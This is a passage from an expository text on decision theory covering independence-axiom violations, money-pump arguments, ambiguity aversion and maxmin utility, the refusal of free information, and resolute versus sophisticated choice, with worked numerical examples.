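The proof fails for the p² agent because the agent's current value for a lottery is not the average of the values it will assign after learning the answer. For lottery B, that average is 0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × 1.65, or about 1.07, but the agent values B at 0.9901.

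Wakker (1988) showed in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that if an agent can compare all lotteries and has transitive preferences, any violation of independence will lead it to decline free information in some situation. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y but prefers the mixture of Y and Z to the mixture of X and Z. It has to choose between the mixtures, and can first learn for free whether it will get Z. If it learns that it won't, it will choose X. Learning first is therefore equivalent to choosing the mixture of X and Z, which it likes less, so it declines to learn.

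This works only if a single chance event settles both mixtures. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, points out that if each mixture had its own die roll, an agent that learned both results could pick the mixture that came out better. The agent might then want the information, even though it violates independence.

The p² agent does not dislike information as such. According to Schlee's *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, perfect information never has negative value for an agent that satisfies a weak dominance condition. If the p² agent could learn its exact ticket number, it would choose B on tickets 90 to 99 and A on ticket 100. This plan guarantees at least $1 million and gives a 10% chance of $5 million, and the agent values it at 1.01. So it would pay up to 0.01 to learn the exact number, and almost as much to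 avoid learning only that the number is above 89.

Refusing free information may sometimes be reasonable. In the *Commentaries*, the economist David Kelsey gives the example of someone who may have a gene that kills at about 40 and declines a test because they don't want to live with the knowledge. But this person cares about avoiding dread of the result, and Wakker assumes that hearing the answer changes nothing else the agent values. The p² agent has no dread to avoid and refuses because it expects the information to change what it does.

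In a 2010 paper, Buchak argued that such refusals can make sense because evidence can mislead. If the agent learns that its ticket is one of the last eleven, it will gamble, and on ticket 100 it will end up with nothing instead of a million. For an expected-utility maximizer, the chance of being led to a better choice always outweighs this risk, but for a more cautious agent it may not. Buchak also suggested that even if refusing evidence serves an agent's goals, it could still be wrong for one that aims for accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue against this suggestion by showing that an agent following Buchak's rule will sometimes avoid free evidence even if it values only an accurate degree of belief in the proposition the evidence concerns. They leave open whether this counts against Buchak's rule or against the idea that one should always look at free evidence.

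Good's theorem also has critics outside this debate. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that it may be false, and that gathering information is rational only when it is a way to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. The p² agent's refusal to hear the answer would look no better on their view, because its choice between A and B would depend on the answer if it heard it.

### Hammond's theorem

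An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later point in a decision tree, it carries out the plan it preferred at the start. It is separable if, at each point, it considers only what can still happen from there. Hammond (1988) proved in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* that an agent with both properties must satisfy independence, so a separable agent that violates independence can make later choices that conflict with its plans.

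The core of the proof is a small decision tree. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y. With probability p it gets to choose between X and Y, and otherwise it gets Z.

1. By separability, the agent ignores the Z it might have received, so it chooses X.
2. By dynamic consistency, the plan it carries out is the one it preferred at the start, so it preferred planning to choose X.
3. Planning to choose X gives it pX + (1 − p)Z, and planning to choose Y gives it pY + (1 − p)Z. It therefore prefers the first mixture to the second, as independence requires.

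The last step also assumes that the agent ranks plans by the overall probabilities they give to each prize. The p² agent does this, so it can't be both dynamically consistent and separable. The naive and sophisticated choosers keep separability, while a resolute chooser gives it up and sticks to its original plan.

Hammond worded the two conditions differently. He required behaviour to be consistent in subtrees, meaning that the agent chooses at a later point as it would if the tree had started there, which amounts to separability. His other condition, "consequentialism", is that the consequences an agent chooses must not depend on the structure of the tree. It rests on what he called, in a passage that Levi quotes, an "almost unquestioned hypothesis" of decision theory, that we value acts by their consequences. But an agent can satisfy consequentialism in this sense and still violate independence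 if it gives up consistency in subtrees. A resolute p² agent cares only about consequences and their probabilities, and it chooses A over B whatever the shape of the tree. It does reject the further demand that consequences it has already escaped or missed must not affect its choice. In a 2022 paper, Hammond asks instead what an agent must do to avoid consequences it could predict it would regret, and independence is again among the conditions.

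### Gustafsson's money pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* uses the same kind of tree as Hammond's theorem, but adds trades and losses to argue that the agent can be exploited. It also lists the assumptions this argument needs. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, but prefers the mixture of Y and Z to the mixture of X and Z. It starts with the mixture of Y and Z. A trader first offers to swap this for the same mixture with a small fee taken off every outcome. If the agent refuses and then gets Y, the trader offers to swap Y for X.

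The agent would accept that swap, so if it refused the first offer, it would end up with the mixture of X and Z. It would rather pay the fee. The sophisticated p² agent was in this position, with the gamble as X and $1 million as both Y and Z.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

- Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.
- Foresight: the agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least at points it can reach without having chosen irrationally.
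- Small fees: if the agent prefers one lottery to another, there is some loss small enough that it would accept it and still prefer the first.
- Unexploitability: a rational agent that knows the whole sequence does not pay for something it could have kept by walking away from every offer.
- Possibility: the agent could actually face this tree, with these outcomes.
- Generality: if certain preferences would force an agent to break a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

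The p² agent gains little by denying the assumption about fees. An agent that cares only about indivisible things might have no small loss to accept, but the trader could instead ask it to accept a small chance of a larger loss. Denying that the tree is possible would help an agent that cares about what it turned down, because "$1 million" and "$1 million after refusing a gamble" might be different outcomes for that agent. This doesn't help the p² agent, which cares only about the prizes.

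Foresight is also hard to give up. Many arguments that use backward induction assume that an agent would still trust itself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice, which is doubtful. This argument doesn't, because the agent's predicted move is to pay the fee, and after that it has no more choices. An agent without foresight would avoid this form of exploitation but could be exploited in the same way as the naive chooser.

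The remaining assumptions are separability, unexploitability and generality. Resolute choosers deny separability. Someone who thinks the free million was never available to the sophisticated chooser will deny unexploitability, but must then accept that a rational agent may pay to protect itself from its own preferences. Denying generality limits what we can conclude from a loss in one decision tree.

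This money pump works directly only against outright reversals, not against an agent that prefers X to Y but is indifferent between the two mixtures. Covering that case requires also assuming that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and that making one prize worse makes the whole lottery worse. Subtracting a small enough fee from X then leaves it better than Y, but makes the mixture containing it worse than the mixture containing Y. This is an outright reversal, which the trader can exploit as before.

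### A pump for any Allais chooser

The two Allais choices alone don't determine what an agent would prefer on the last eleven tickets, so Gustafsson adapts an older argument by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa into a money pump that relies only on those two choices.

Suppose the p² agent will get lottery C if a coin lands heads and lottery B if it lands tails. After the toss, a trader will offer to replace C with D, or B with A, for a fee of 0.005. The agent would pay up to 0.0079 for the first swap and up to 0.0099 for the second, so it knows it will accept whichever offer it gets.

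Before the toss, however, the swaps achieve nothing:

| | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| C on heads, B on tails | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| D on heads, A on tails | 45% | 50% | 5% |

The agent values these chances at 0.305, but it expects to pay 0.005 after the toss, which leaves it with 0.300. If the trader offers to go away for 0.004, the agent pays and keeps 0.301. It could have kept 0.305 by refusing every offer.

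This version adds a mild dominance assumption, that the agent prefers a lottery without a fee to the same lottery with the fee deducted. Gustafsson notes that Buchak accepts a stronger principle. She therefore cannot defend the Allais choices by rejecting dominance, and has to challenge one of the assumptions about choosing over time.

### What the loss proves

These losses are small. The sophisticated agent loses at most 0.0099, less than 1% of the difference in utility between nothing and $1 million. To collect even that, the trader has to know the agent's preferences and arrange the right offers. Whether real AI systems would face such decision trees is a separate question. Gustafsson thinks the agent's willingness to pay reveals a fault in its preferences that is there even if no trader ever exploits it. He isn't claiming that money pumps are an effective way to make money.

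The argument is most open to doubt where it moves from one possible tree to irrationality in general. Any agent can do badly in a situation designed to punish it. A mind-reader could fine everyone who satisfies the independence axiom, but that would not be evidence against the axiom. The money pump is stronger evidence because nobody fines the p² agent. It can refuse every offer, and would be better off doing so by the standards it has at the start. The trader only exposes a conflict between what the agent wants at the start and what it will want later, which exists in any tree with the same structure.

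The charge also holds only if expected-utility maximizers can avoid the same exploitation. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that a money-pump argument must also show that other preferences are safe, and that there are many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability. One worry concerns an endless series of offers, each of which adds a little money, where an agent that never stops accepting loses all its gains and pays a penalty. Wherever an expected-utility maximizer stops, it could have had more by stopping later. Gustafsson replies that missing a gain is different from paying for what one already had, and that a maximizer with foresight won't accept every offer because it can foresee the loss. This reply defends expected utility, but it also means that the money-pump argument can't treat every avoidable shortfall as a sign of irrationality.

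Even if the p² agent's preferences are at fault, it would not do better by its own standards if it adopted expected utility. An expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities pays no fee and gets lottery B. The sophisticated p² agent pays 0.005 and gets a sure million minus the fee. The p² agent values its own result at 0.995 and the maximizer's at 0.9901, so it would rather be exploited than choose as the maximizer does. It would most like to get the million without the fee, which it could do by keeping its attitude to risk and sticking to its plan.

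## Ambiguity aversion and worst-case decision rules

The p² agent breaks the independence axiom even though it knows every probability it faces. An agent can also break the axiom because of ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known probabilities over comparable bets with unknown ones. The best-known rule for such agents values each option by its worst case over a range of probabilities. An agent that follows this rule will pay to avoid hearing certain free news, whatever the news turns out to be.

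### Ellsberg's urns

Two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. The first holds 50 of each colour, and the agent knows nothing about the mix in the second. The agent picks an urn and wins $100 if it correctly names the colour of a ball drawn from it. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on the first urn.

No single probability fits these choices. Let q be the agent's probability of drawing red from the second urn. If it prefers to bet on red from the first urn, q must be below 0.5. If it also prefers to bet on black from the first urn, 1 − q must be below 0.5, so q must be above 0.5. Changing the agent's utility function can't remove the contradiction, because every bet has the same two prizes.

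Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that such choices are deliberate and orderly, and that no assignment of probabilities can describe them even approximately. His second problem uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent chooses between the first two bets below, and then between the last two:

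| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | nothing | nothing |
| Bet on black | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | nothing | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer red to black in the first pair, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" in the second. Both times they choose the bet with a known chance of winning, 1/3 in the first pair and 2/3 in the second. But the pairs differ only in the yellow column, where both bets in each pair pay the same, so these choices violate the sure-thing principle, just as the Allais choices do. Savage had corrected his own Allais choices after reflection, but when Ellsberg gave him the urn problems, Savage violated his own principle and stood by his choices.

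### Valuing an option by its worst case

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that an agent in this position has a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one. It values an option f by its lowest expected utility over the set:

V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s)u(f(s)),

where s runs over the possible states of the world. This is maxmin expected utility, and some AI researchers have built on it in a theory of worst-case agents called infra-Bayesianism.

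Suppose the maxmin agent's utility is linear in dollars and it puts the share of red balls in the second urn between 0.25 and 0.75. A $100 bet on a fair coin is worth $50 to the agent, because every distribution in the set gives heads a probability of 0.5. A $100 bet on red is worth $25, because in the worst case only a quarter of the balls are red. The same bet on black is also worth $25, because in its worst case three-quarters of the balls are red. No single distribution fits the agent's choices, because it judges the bets on red and black by different distributions.

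Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences take this form exactly when they satisfy a list of axioms. The agent's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and it must like one option at least as much as another if the first is at least as good in every state. The certainty independence axiom requires the agent to obey the independence axiom when Z is the same lottery in every state. The uncertainty aversion axiom requires an agent that is indifferent between two options to like a mixture of them at least as much as either. The theorem derives the set C from the agent's preferences, so a wide set may reflect the agent's caution as much as a lack of evidence.

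Schmeidler's **Choquet expected utility** replaces probabilities with weights, and the weights of two mutually exclusive events need not add up to the weight of "one or the other". It orders the outcomes from worst to best, as rank-dependent utility does, and multiplies each increase in utility from one outcome to the next by v(E), the weight of the event E that the agent gets the higher outcome or a better one. Weights of 0.25 for red, 0.25 for black and 1 for "red or black" again make each bet on the second urn worth $25.

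**The smooth model**, published by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji in 2005, assigns a probability μ(P) to each candidate distribution P. It applies a concave function φ to the expected utility under each distribution, then averages the results, weighted by μ: V(f) = Σ μ(P)φ(EU(f | P)). If the red share is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75 and φ is the square root, a bet on red is worth the same as a sure $46.65.

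The Choquet rule connects these agents to the p² agent. Weights are convex if v(A or B) + v(A and B) is always at least v(A) + v(B). Gilboa and Schmeidler report that the Choquet value is then the lowest expected utility over all distributions that give every event at least its weight. Squaring probabilities produces convex weights, so the p² agent also judges lotteries by a worst case, although unlike the other agents it knows the probabilities. For lottery B in the Allais problem, its worst distribution gives ticket 100 a probability of 1.99% instead of 1%, and tickets 90 to 99 a probability of 1% instead of 10%. The expected utility under that distribution is 0.9901, as before.

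Most people choose much less cautiously than the maxmin rule would. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three securities, each of which paid out in one of three states. The subjects knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the other two shared the remaining 2/3. One of the rules fitted to their choices takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases, with weight α on the worst. Maxmin corresponds to α = 1, and α = 1/2 gives the same choices as expected utility in this experiment. The best-fitting values of α clustered just above 1/2.

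Subjects differed widely. This rule explained the choices of 43% of subjects better than a rule that treats all three states as equally likely without requiring expected utility, while the second rule did better for 45%. Expected utility with equal probabilities closely fitted 29% of subjects, meaning that their choices fitted the rule after less than a tenth of each budget was set aside. Rules that allow several probability distributions closely fitted at most 68%.

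These choices may also come from a habit that makes sense elsewhere. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, suggest that people are used to dealing with others who can rig the odds, and wrongly carry their suspicion over to urns that nobody has rigged. An expected-utility maximizer would also avoid the unknown urn if it thought the person offering the bet had picked the balls. So avoiding unknown odds is evidence of ambiguity aversion only when the agent has no reason to suspect manipulation.

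### How hedging breaks independence

The maxmin agent violates independence because two ambiguous bets can hedge each other. Let X be a sure $30, Y the bet on red from the second urn, and Z the bet on black from the same urn. The agent prefers X to Y because it values X at $30 and Y at $25. A fair coin toss then mixes each option with Z. Heads gives X in the first mixture and Y in the second, and tails gives Z in both.

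If the red share is q, the mixture of X and Z has an expected payout of 15 + 50(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 0.75, so the agent values the mixture at $27.50. The mixture of Y and Z has an expected payout of 50q + 50(1 − q), which is $50 whatever q is. The agent therefore prefers the mixture of Y and Z, although it prefers X to Y. This outright reversal violates even the weaker version of the independence axiom.

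Certainty independence survives because mixing in a lottery that ignores the colour of the ball changes the expected utility under every distribution in the same way, so the worst distribution for an option is still the worst. But mixing the bet on black into the bet on red adds most under the distributions where the bet on red does badly, which can change which distribution is worst. When the agent knows all the probabilities, it has nothing to hedge, so it maximizes expected utility and would never make the Allais choices.

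A coin flip can hedge against ambiguity, but only until the coin lands. Elga and Gustafsson describe a patient who can choose a well-studied procedure with a 50% chance of a cure or one of two new procedures. Exactly one of the new procedures would work, but nobody knows how likely each is to be the one. If the patient picks between them with a fair coin, the chance of a cure is exactly 50%, the same as with the well-studied procedure. Once the coin lands, the patient faces one particular new procedure with unknown odds, and an ambiguity-averse patient would pay to switch to the well-studied one.

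### News that makes a fair coin ambiguous

Learning something can have the same effect as the coin landing. Suppose the maxmin agent holds the $100 bet on heads. Someone tosses the coin, draws a ball from the second urn, and offers to tell the agent whether the two "agree", meaning heads and red, or tails and black.

If the red share is q, the chance of heads and red is q/2 and the chance of tails and black is (1 − q)/2. The chance that they agree is therefore 1/2, whatever q is. Bayes' rule then gives

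P(heads | agree) = q and P(heads | disagree) = 1 − q.

Since q can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, the probability of heads after either answer can be too. The agent valued its bet at $50 before hearing the answer and values it at $25 afterwards, whichever answer it hears.

If the urn is mostly red, the news "agree" is evidence for heads, and if it is mostly black, "agree" is evidence for tails. For an agent that gave red a probability of 0.5, these possibilities would cancel, and heads would stay at 0.5. The maxmin agent has no single probability for red, so it can't tell whether the news favors heads or tails.

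Statisticians call this dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe it as a uniform loss of precision and note that it conflicts with Good's result that free information is worth having. In this example, dilation also occurs if the agent instead updates the set by keeping only the distributions that made the news most likely, because every distribution gave "agree" a probability of 1/2 and so the agent keeps them all.

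A trader can charge the agent for this. Suppose the agent knows that the trader will offer $40 for its bet after the announcement. It will then value the bet at $25 and sell, so it will end up with $40 if the announcement goes ahead. The trader offers to cancel both the announcement and the later offer for $1. The agent pays, because keeping the bet after paying $1 is worth $49 to it. It would have paid up to $10, even though it could have kept the bet for free by refusing to sell after the announcement.

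Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially odd because the usual reason for allowing ambiguity aversion is that the agent lacks reliable information. One would expect such an agent to value information at least as much as anyone else.

### Elga and Gustafsson's proof

The example relies on the maxmin rule and a particular way of updating. Elga and Gustafsson prove that the problem affects nearly any agent that treats ambiguous bets differently from unambiguous ones, whatever rule it uses. They assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, before and after it learns something, and that how much it likes each outcome doesn't change.

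**Ambiguity sensitivity.** Suppose proposition H, such as that the coin landed heads, is less ambiguous than proposition U, such as that the ball is red. An agent is ambiguity-averse about them if, for some pair of prizes, it prefers betting on H to betting on U and also prefers betting against H to betting against U. In the example, it would rather bet on heads than on red, and on tails than on black. An agent that likes ambiguity has the opposite preferences, and the proof covers it with H and U swapped. The definition applies however the agent represents its uncertainty, because it doesn't mention sets of distributions or weights.

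**Learning Elimination** is the requirement that, once an agent has learned something, its preference between two bets depends only on what they pay in the states that are still possible. If the agent learns that the winning number in a lottery from 1 to 500 is either 5 or 18, it should compare two tickets only by what they pay on 5 and 18. The sure-thing principle, by contrast, restricts the agent's preferences before it learns anything. Many theories that reject the sure-thing principle, including Buchak's and maxmin expected utility, are compatible with Learning Elimination.

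**The preference reversal.** Suppose the agent is about to learn whether the coin and the ball agree. If they agree, bets on heads and red pay in the same states, and so do bets on tails and black. Learning Elimination then implies that the agent will be indifferent between the two bets in each pair.

If they disagree, red pays exactly when tails does, and black pays exactly when heads does. There are then two possibilities:

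1. The agent, on learning this, prefers tails to heads. Then it also prefers red to heads. So it prefers heads to red now, but will like red at least as much whichever answer it hears.
2. The agent likes heads at least as much as tails. Then it also likes black at least as much as tails. So it prefers tails to black now, but will like black at least as much whichever answer it hears.

Because the agent's preferences are complete, one of these must hold, so there is always a pair of bets on which it can foresee changing its mind. It can't dismiss either answer as too unlikely to matter. If it treated "disagree" as negligible, for example, it would already be indifferent between heads and red.

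**The money pump.** The last step relies on the same assumptions about small fees as Gustafsson's money pumps. Suppose the first case holds and the agent starts with the bet on heads, minus $1. It can pay another $1 to avoid hearing the answer. Otherwise it will hear the answer and can then swap its bet for the bet on red.

For the maxmin agent, the bet on heads minus $1 is worth $49 at the start and $24 after either answer, while the bet on red is worth $25 throughout. The agent foresees that it will swap and end up with the bet on red, which it now values at $25. To avoid this, it pays a second dollar and keeps a bet worth $48, when it could have kept the one worth $49 by refusing every offer. The proof subtracts the first dollar at the start because otherwise the agent might be indifferent to the swap, and then nobody could predict what it would do.

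Like Gustafsson's earlier money pump, this one requires only modest foresight from the agent. It also has a version for naive choosers, in which the agent starts with the bet on red plus $1, swaps it for the bet on heads, hears the news, and then swaps again for the bet on red without the dollar.

### What the proof adds

Earlier results showed parts of this for narrower groups of agents. In 1988 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed that ambiguity-averse agents with complete preferences can make a sequence of choices that leaves them with something they ranked below an outcome they could have guaranteed. His result requires lotteries with given probabilities and uses a stronger form of backward induction, under which agents expect to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally.

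In 1993, Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton dropped the sure-thing principle from Savage's axioms and modified the others. They proved that a dynamically consistent agent that satisfies the modified axioms must have beliefs that fit a single probability distribution. Under one of these axioms, the size of the prize doesn't affect which of two events an agent would rather bet on. Elga and Gustafsson don't need this axiom, and they derive an actual loss rather than an inconsistency.

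Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed how a naive agent loses money. In their example, with the colours changed to match Ellsberg's urn and the prize set at $100, the agent starts with a bet on "red or yellow". For $1 it can learn whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, choose between red and black. The agent thinks the share of black balls could be anything from 0 to 2/3. At the start it values "black or yellow" at $66.67 and "red or yellow" at $33.33, so it pays the $1, planning to choose black.

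If the ball isn't yellow, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red anything from 1/3 to 1. A bet on black is now worth nothing to the agent and a bet on red is worth $33.33, so it chooses red and has paid $1 for the bet it already held. Al-Najjar and Weinstein thought a sophisticated agent would avoid such losses and would merely refuse information. Elga and Gustafsson show that a sophisticated agent can also lose money, since someone can charge it for refusing information.

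The proof assumes completeness, so it doesn't cover agents with gaps in their preferences, such as those Levi describes, although Gustafsson has a separate money pump for them. It also doesn't apply to an agent that uses ambiguity only to break exact ties, because even the smallest fee outweighs that agent's dislike of ambiguity. Elga and Gustafsson don't count such an agent as ambiguity-sensitive, since its choices match those of some expected-utility maximizer.

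### What an ambiguity-averse agent can give up

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Siniscalchi points out that an agent can't have all three of unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, separability and dynamic consistency.

Siniscalchi would give up dynamic consistency and accept the consequences. On this view, the maxmin agent pays to avoid the news about the coin and the urn because it can't commit to keeping its bet, not because it dislikes the news itself. If it could commit, hearing the news would do it no harm, because it could plan to ignore it. Without commitment, staying ignorant is the next best option. Siniscalchi sees this as a reasonable trade-off between the value of information and the value of commitment.

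Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the need for commitment is itself the fault. In their view, it makes sense to commit in advance against an opponent or an addiction, because one can't reason those away. But an agent constructs its own way of handling uncertainty and can revise it if it leads to silly results. Siniscalchi answers that if the agent has looked at these consequences and still has the same preferences, calling them irrational only expresses the critic's own taste. This defends the agent against the charge of confusion, but the agent still takes the loss, and it would itself rather have the bet without the fee.

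#### Planning for the order of the news

*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) keeps separability and dynamic consistency and instead restricts the set of distributions. The paper fixes in advance what the agent will learn about and when. The set must then be "rectangular", which means that if you take the probabilities for the next piece of news from one distribution in the set, and the probabilities for what follows each possible piece of news from any others, the combined distribution is also in the set. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent that follows the maxmin axioms at every point is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule.

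In the coin and urn example, making the set rectangular stops the agent from paying to avoid the news, but it also removes the agent's preference for the coin over the urn. In the original set, a red share of 0.25 makes heads 25% likely after "agree" and 75% likely after "disagree", and a red share of 0.75 reverses these probabilities. A rectangular set must also include the combination in which heads is 25% likely after both answers. Under that combination, heads is 25% likely before the agent hears anything, so the agent values its bet on a fair coin at $25.

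Epstein and Schneider give a similar example with the three-colour urn. The agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red, thinks that between 1/6 and 1/2 are black, and will first learn whether the ball drawn is yellow. With the original set of distributions and a $100 prize, it values "black or yellow" at $66.67 and "red or yellow" at $50, which is Ellsberg's pattern. The smallest rectangular set containing the original one includes distributions that give red a probability as high as 5/9, even though the agent knows it is 1/3. With this larger set, "black or yellow" is worth only $44.44 and "red or yellow" is still worth $50, so the agent now prefers "red or yellow".

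Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is hard to defend in this case. They reply that the enlarged set need not describe what the agent thinks possible, because it also builds in how the agent will evaluate its options later. So the agent needn't believe the coin is biased. But it still won't pay more for a bet on the coin than for a bet on the urn, so the distinction doesn't restore the preference that ambiguity aversion was meant to allow.

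Rectangularity is more natural when the agent is uncertain about each step separately. Epstein and Schneider describe a quantity that rises or falls by 1 each period, where the agent knows only that the chance of a rise lies within some interval. If the chance can differ from one period to the next, combining any value now with any value later introduces no implausible cases, and the agent can stay ambiguity-averse about each step.

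Even then, the agent is protected only for the questions it planned for. A set that is rectangular when the agent will first learn whether the ball is yellow may not be rectangular if it will first learn whether the ball is red. If the agent in the last example still prefers a bet on a fair coin to a bet either way on the next step, it meets Elga and Gustafsson's definition, and a trader can exploit it by offering to reveal whether the coin and the next step agree.

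#### Letting the plan shape the update

The remaining option is to give up both separability and Learning Elimination. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed that the agent should update in whatever way keeps its original plan acceptable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein apply this to the three-colour urn. An agent that planned to choose black if the ball wasn't yellow would discard every distribution in which the share of black balls is below 1/6. Red and black are then worth $33.33 each, so the agent has no reason to abandon its plan.

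Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this agent lets sunk costs affect its choices. Suppose it can pay $30 at the start to receive $100 if the ball is yellow, and will choose between red and black if it isn't. Paying and planning to choose black is worth $36.67, while not paying and planning to choose red is worth $33.33, so it pays and chooses black. If the price were $40, it would not pay, and would choose red. In both cases, it makes its final choice knowing that the ball is red or black, with the same $100 at stake, but it chooses black if it has paid and red if it hasn't.

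The name "sunk cost" is misleading here, because the fee alone never changes the agent's choice. Subtracting $30 from every outcome lowers the maxmin value of every option by $30, so their order stays the same. An agent that paid $30 and got nothing for it would still plan to choose red. The agent here chooses black because it would have won $100 on yellow, which makes black part of a bet with a known 2/3 chance of winning.

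## Avoiding exploitation by sticking to a plan

By Hammond's theorem, an agent that violates independence must give up either dynamic consistency or separability. The agents that lost money in the last two sections kept separability, since at each point they considered only what could still happen. An agent can instead give up separability and carry out the plan it liked best at the start. This avoids the losses, but the agent has to follow the plan even if another option looks better later.

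### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this reply in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. His resolute chooser ranks whole plans at the start, adopts the best one, and carries it out even when it would later prefer something else.

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* illustrates the idea with an example from Hammond. Someone would most like to try an addictive drug and stop while it is still harmless. Their second choice is never to start, and their last is to become an addict. But once they have started, they will prefer to continue. A naive chooser starts, meaning to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and never starts. A resolute chooser starts and then stops as planned.

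The p² agent faces the same kind of problem in the tree with 89% and 11% branches. Before the draw, it prefers the plan of taking $1 million if it draws one of the last eleven tickets, so a resolute p² agent adopts that plan. When that happens, it would rather gamble for $5 million, but it takes the million anyway.

The trader who charged the sophisticated agent to cancel the later offer earns nothing from the resolute agent. The resolute agent can get 1 by turning down both offers, while paying 0.005 would leave it with 0.995. It also has no reason to pay to avoid hearing whether its ticket is one of the last eleven, because it can listen and still take the million. Free information can never make a resolute agent's best plan worse, since the agent can plan to ignore it.

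The coin-toss money pump for Allais choosers also fails against a resolute agent, although the agent pays a fee. The agent will get lottery C on heads and B on tails, and after the toss it can pay 0.005 to replace C with D or B with A. It values this starting position at 0.305. Its best plan is to refuse the swap on heads and pay for it on tails, which it values at 0.3065. The agent is not exploited, because the fee buys a lottery it prefers to the one it had.

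### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended the same behaviour differently. The usual argument against agents that violate independence assumes that, after a chance event, they treat the rest of the decision tree as a new one. Machina thought this was the wrong way to extend their preferences over time. For such an agent, a risk that it ran but that did not materialize is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but still relevant to its later choices.

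Lotito explains how this works. At a later point, the agent keeps the branches that didn't happen in the lottery, with their original probabilities, and compares its remaining options as parts of that whole. On the last eleven tickets, the p² agent then has these values:

| What tickets 1–89 would have paid | Taking the million | Gambling |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 | 0.9901 |
| Nothing | 0.0121 | 0.02 |

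These are the values it gave lotteries A, B, C and D before the draw, so it never wants to change its plan.

Machina's agent and McClennen's end up with the same lotteries, and Lotito considers the two models substantially equivalent. But on the last eleven tickets, McClennen's agent prefers the gamble and takes the million anyway, while Machina's agent prefers the million. A critic can therefore accuse McClennen's agent of acting against its own preferences, but would have to object to the preferences themselves in Machina's case.

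Machina's best-known example is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. The coin lands heads, which means Abigail should get the treat. If the mother ignored that toss, she would want to toss again, and she would never hand over the treat. Instead she gives it to Abigail, which seems sensible.

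*Money-Pump Arguments* replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. On this reading, the mother need not violate independence. The reply seems right, so the example gives little support to the p² agent, which cares only about the prizes.

### Keeping the coin bet

Sticking to a plan also protects the ambiguity-averse agent. The maxmin agent in the earlier example paid $1 to avoid hearing whether the coin and the ball agreed, because after either answer it would have sold its $100 bet on heads for $40.

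A resolute maxmin agent compares whole plans before the announcement:

- Keeping the bet after both answers is worth $50, because the overall chance of heads is 1/2 for any share of red balls, q, in the urn.
- Selling after both answers is worth $40.
- Selling after one answer and keeping the bet after the other is worth $32.50, because in the worst case the agent keeps the bet when heads has only a 25% chance.

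It therefore plans to keep the bet, lets the announcement go ahead, and turns down the $40. It still has the bet and has paid nothing.

After hearing "agree", McClennen's version of this agent would rather have the $40 but refuses it. Machina's version also counts what it would have held after "disagree". If it would have kept the bet then, it wants to keep the bet now, because keeping gives the plan worth $50 and selling gives the mixed plan, worth $32.50. Bets kept after both answers hedge each other, because any q that makes heads unlikely after one answer makes it likely after the other.

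Elga and Gustafsson's proof does not rule out Machina's agent or McClennen's. Machina's agent violates Learning Elimination, the requirement that preferences after learning something depend only on what is still possible. McClennen's agent can satisfy that requirement, but it doesn't act on those later preferences.

### Reasons to keep to the plan

In a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson considers what sticking to a plan could mean and rejects every version. In the simplest version, the agent acts against its own preference. Gustafsson thinks taking the million is irrational if the agent still prefers the gamble and the outcomes already include everything it cares about. The plan was originally better because the agent preferred lottery A to lottery B, but on the last eleven tickets it is no longer choosing between those lotteries.

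The agent could instead change its preferences when it adopts the plan. It would then want the million and avoid the money pump. Gustafsson replies that this supports the case against the original preferences, because the agent had to abandon them to avoid the loss.

Another possibility is that adopting the plan makes the agent unable to deviate from it, as when Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast. But the original decision tree does not include the option of binding oneself. If we add that option, we can also attach a cost to it, and the agent again pays for something it could have had for free.

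The agent might also care about keeping to its plans, or about not being exploited. Gustafsson thinks neither makes sense as a goal in itself. The agent's reasons for a plan may no longer hold, and having once adopted the plan is not a further reason to follow it. Likewise, once the chance to keep something for free has passed, losing it is a sunk cost. He treats Machina's approach, in which the agent's preferences depend on parts of the decision tree it can no longer reach, as a version of this one.

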